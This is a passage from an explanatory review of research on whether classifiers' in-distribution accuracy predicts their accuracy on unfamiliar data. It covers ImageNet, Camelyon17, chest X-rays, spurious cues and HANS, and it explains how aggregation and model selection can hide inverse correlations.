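Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found more hopeful evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested whether classifiers that do better on ordinary test data also do better on unfamiliar data. If so, developers can reduce untested failures just by improving accuracy. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on data from a different source, with both scales stretched near 0% and 100%.

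The points often fell very close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Accuracy was often lower on the new data, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Changing the training set size or the length of training generally moved a model along the line.

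Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, the new data came from a hospital outside the training set that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new one.

A straight line may mean only that the new data does not test for shortcuts. When the data does test for them, the ranking of classifiers can reverse. In the two-cue example, the classifier that follows the background is more accurate only until the background stops carrying information. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), sets out the conditions under which new data reveals reliance on spurious features, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions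 hold. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show the line, which suggests that they are poor tests of such reliance.

The choice of models can also hide a conflict between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17. They retrained each network's final layer with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within most of the networks, further training slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they also trained classifiers to rely on different features from one another. It vanished when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, as a typical comparison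 would. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Averaging over many images can hide the same conflict. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. Across the models, accuracy on 71,433 X-rays from a different source correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on held-out data. The researchers then searched for a subset of those X-rays on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60.

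A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the images were chosen with one group of models and the correlation was measured with another. The result also held when the two groups had different designs. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation.

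However, a much smaller group of images could produce the negative trend in the subset of 55,000. The rest could be images that every model classifies correctly, which raise all the models' scores equally and have little effect on the correlation. The result is therefore good evidence that better models do worse on some patients, but not that they do worse on three-quarters of them. It also does not identify the cue responsible, although the subset did contain a different share of patients with certain lung conditions and medical devices. In the published version, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of example.

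Other work shows that the relationship depends on training and on the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used images of digits whose colour was correlated with the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models learned them all, models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on new data. With correct labels, or when training stopped early, the two rose together. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that with a spurious correlation, plotting accuracy on new data against ordinary accuracy gives a crescent instead of a line. It also examines predicting accuracy on unlabelled data from how often models agree. With a spurious correlation, agreement was higher than accuracy, so this method would overestimate accuracy.

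Accuracy on the worst group of inputs, which is meant to expose shortcuts, may not be a reliable guide either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies how models trained on data from several sources perform when the relationship between source and label changes. Worst-group accuracy before the change did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy after it, but the comparison used only five random seeds, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

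A good result on one out-of-distribution test might still predict good results on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one dataset and, at many points during training, measured its accuracy on seven others, including HANS. They calculated how much better or worse each result was than the model's in-distribution accuracy would predict, and correlated these differences between datasets.

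No consistent pattern emerged. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The models learned from at most 128 examples each, so the results might be steadier with more training data. Even so, testers have no good reason to treat a pass on HANS as evidence about a different shortcut, so they need a separate set of conflict inputs for each shortcut.
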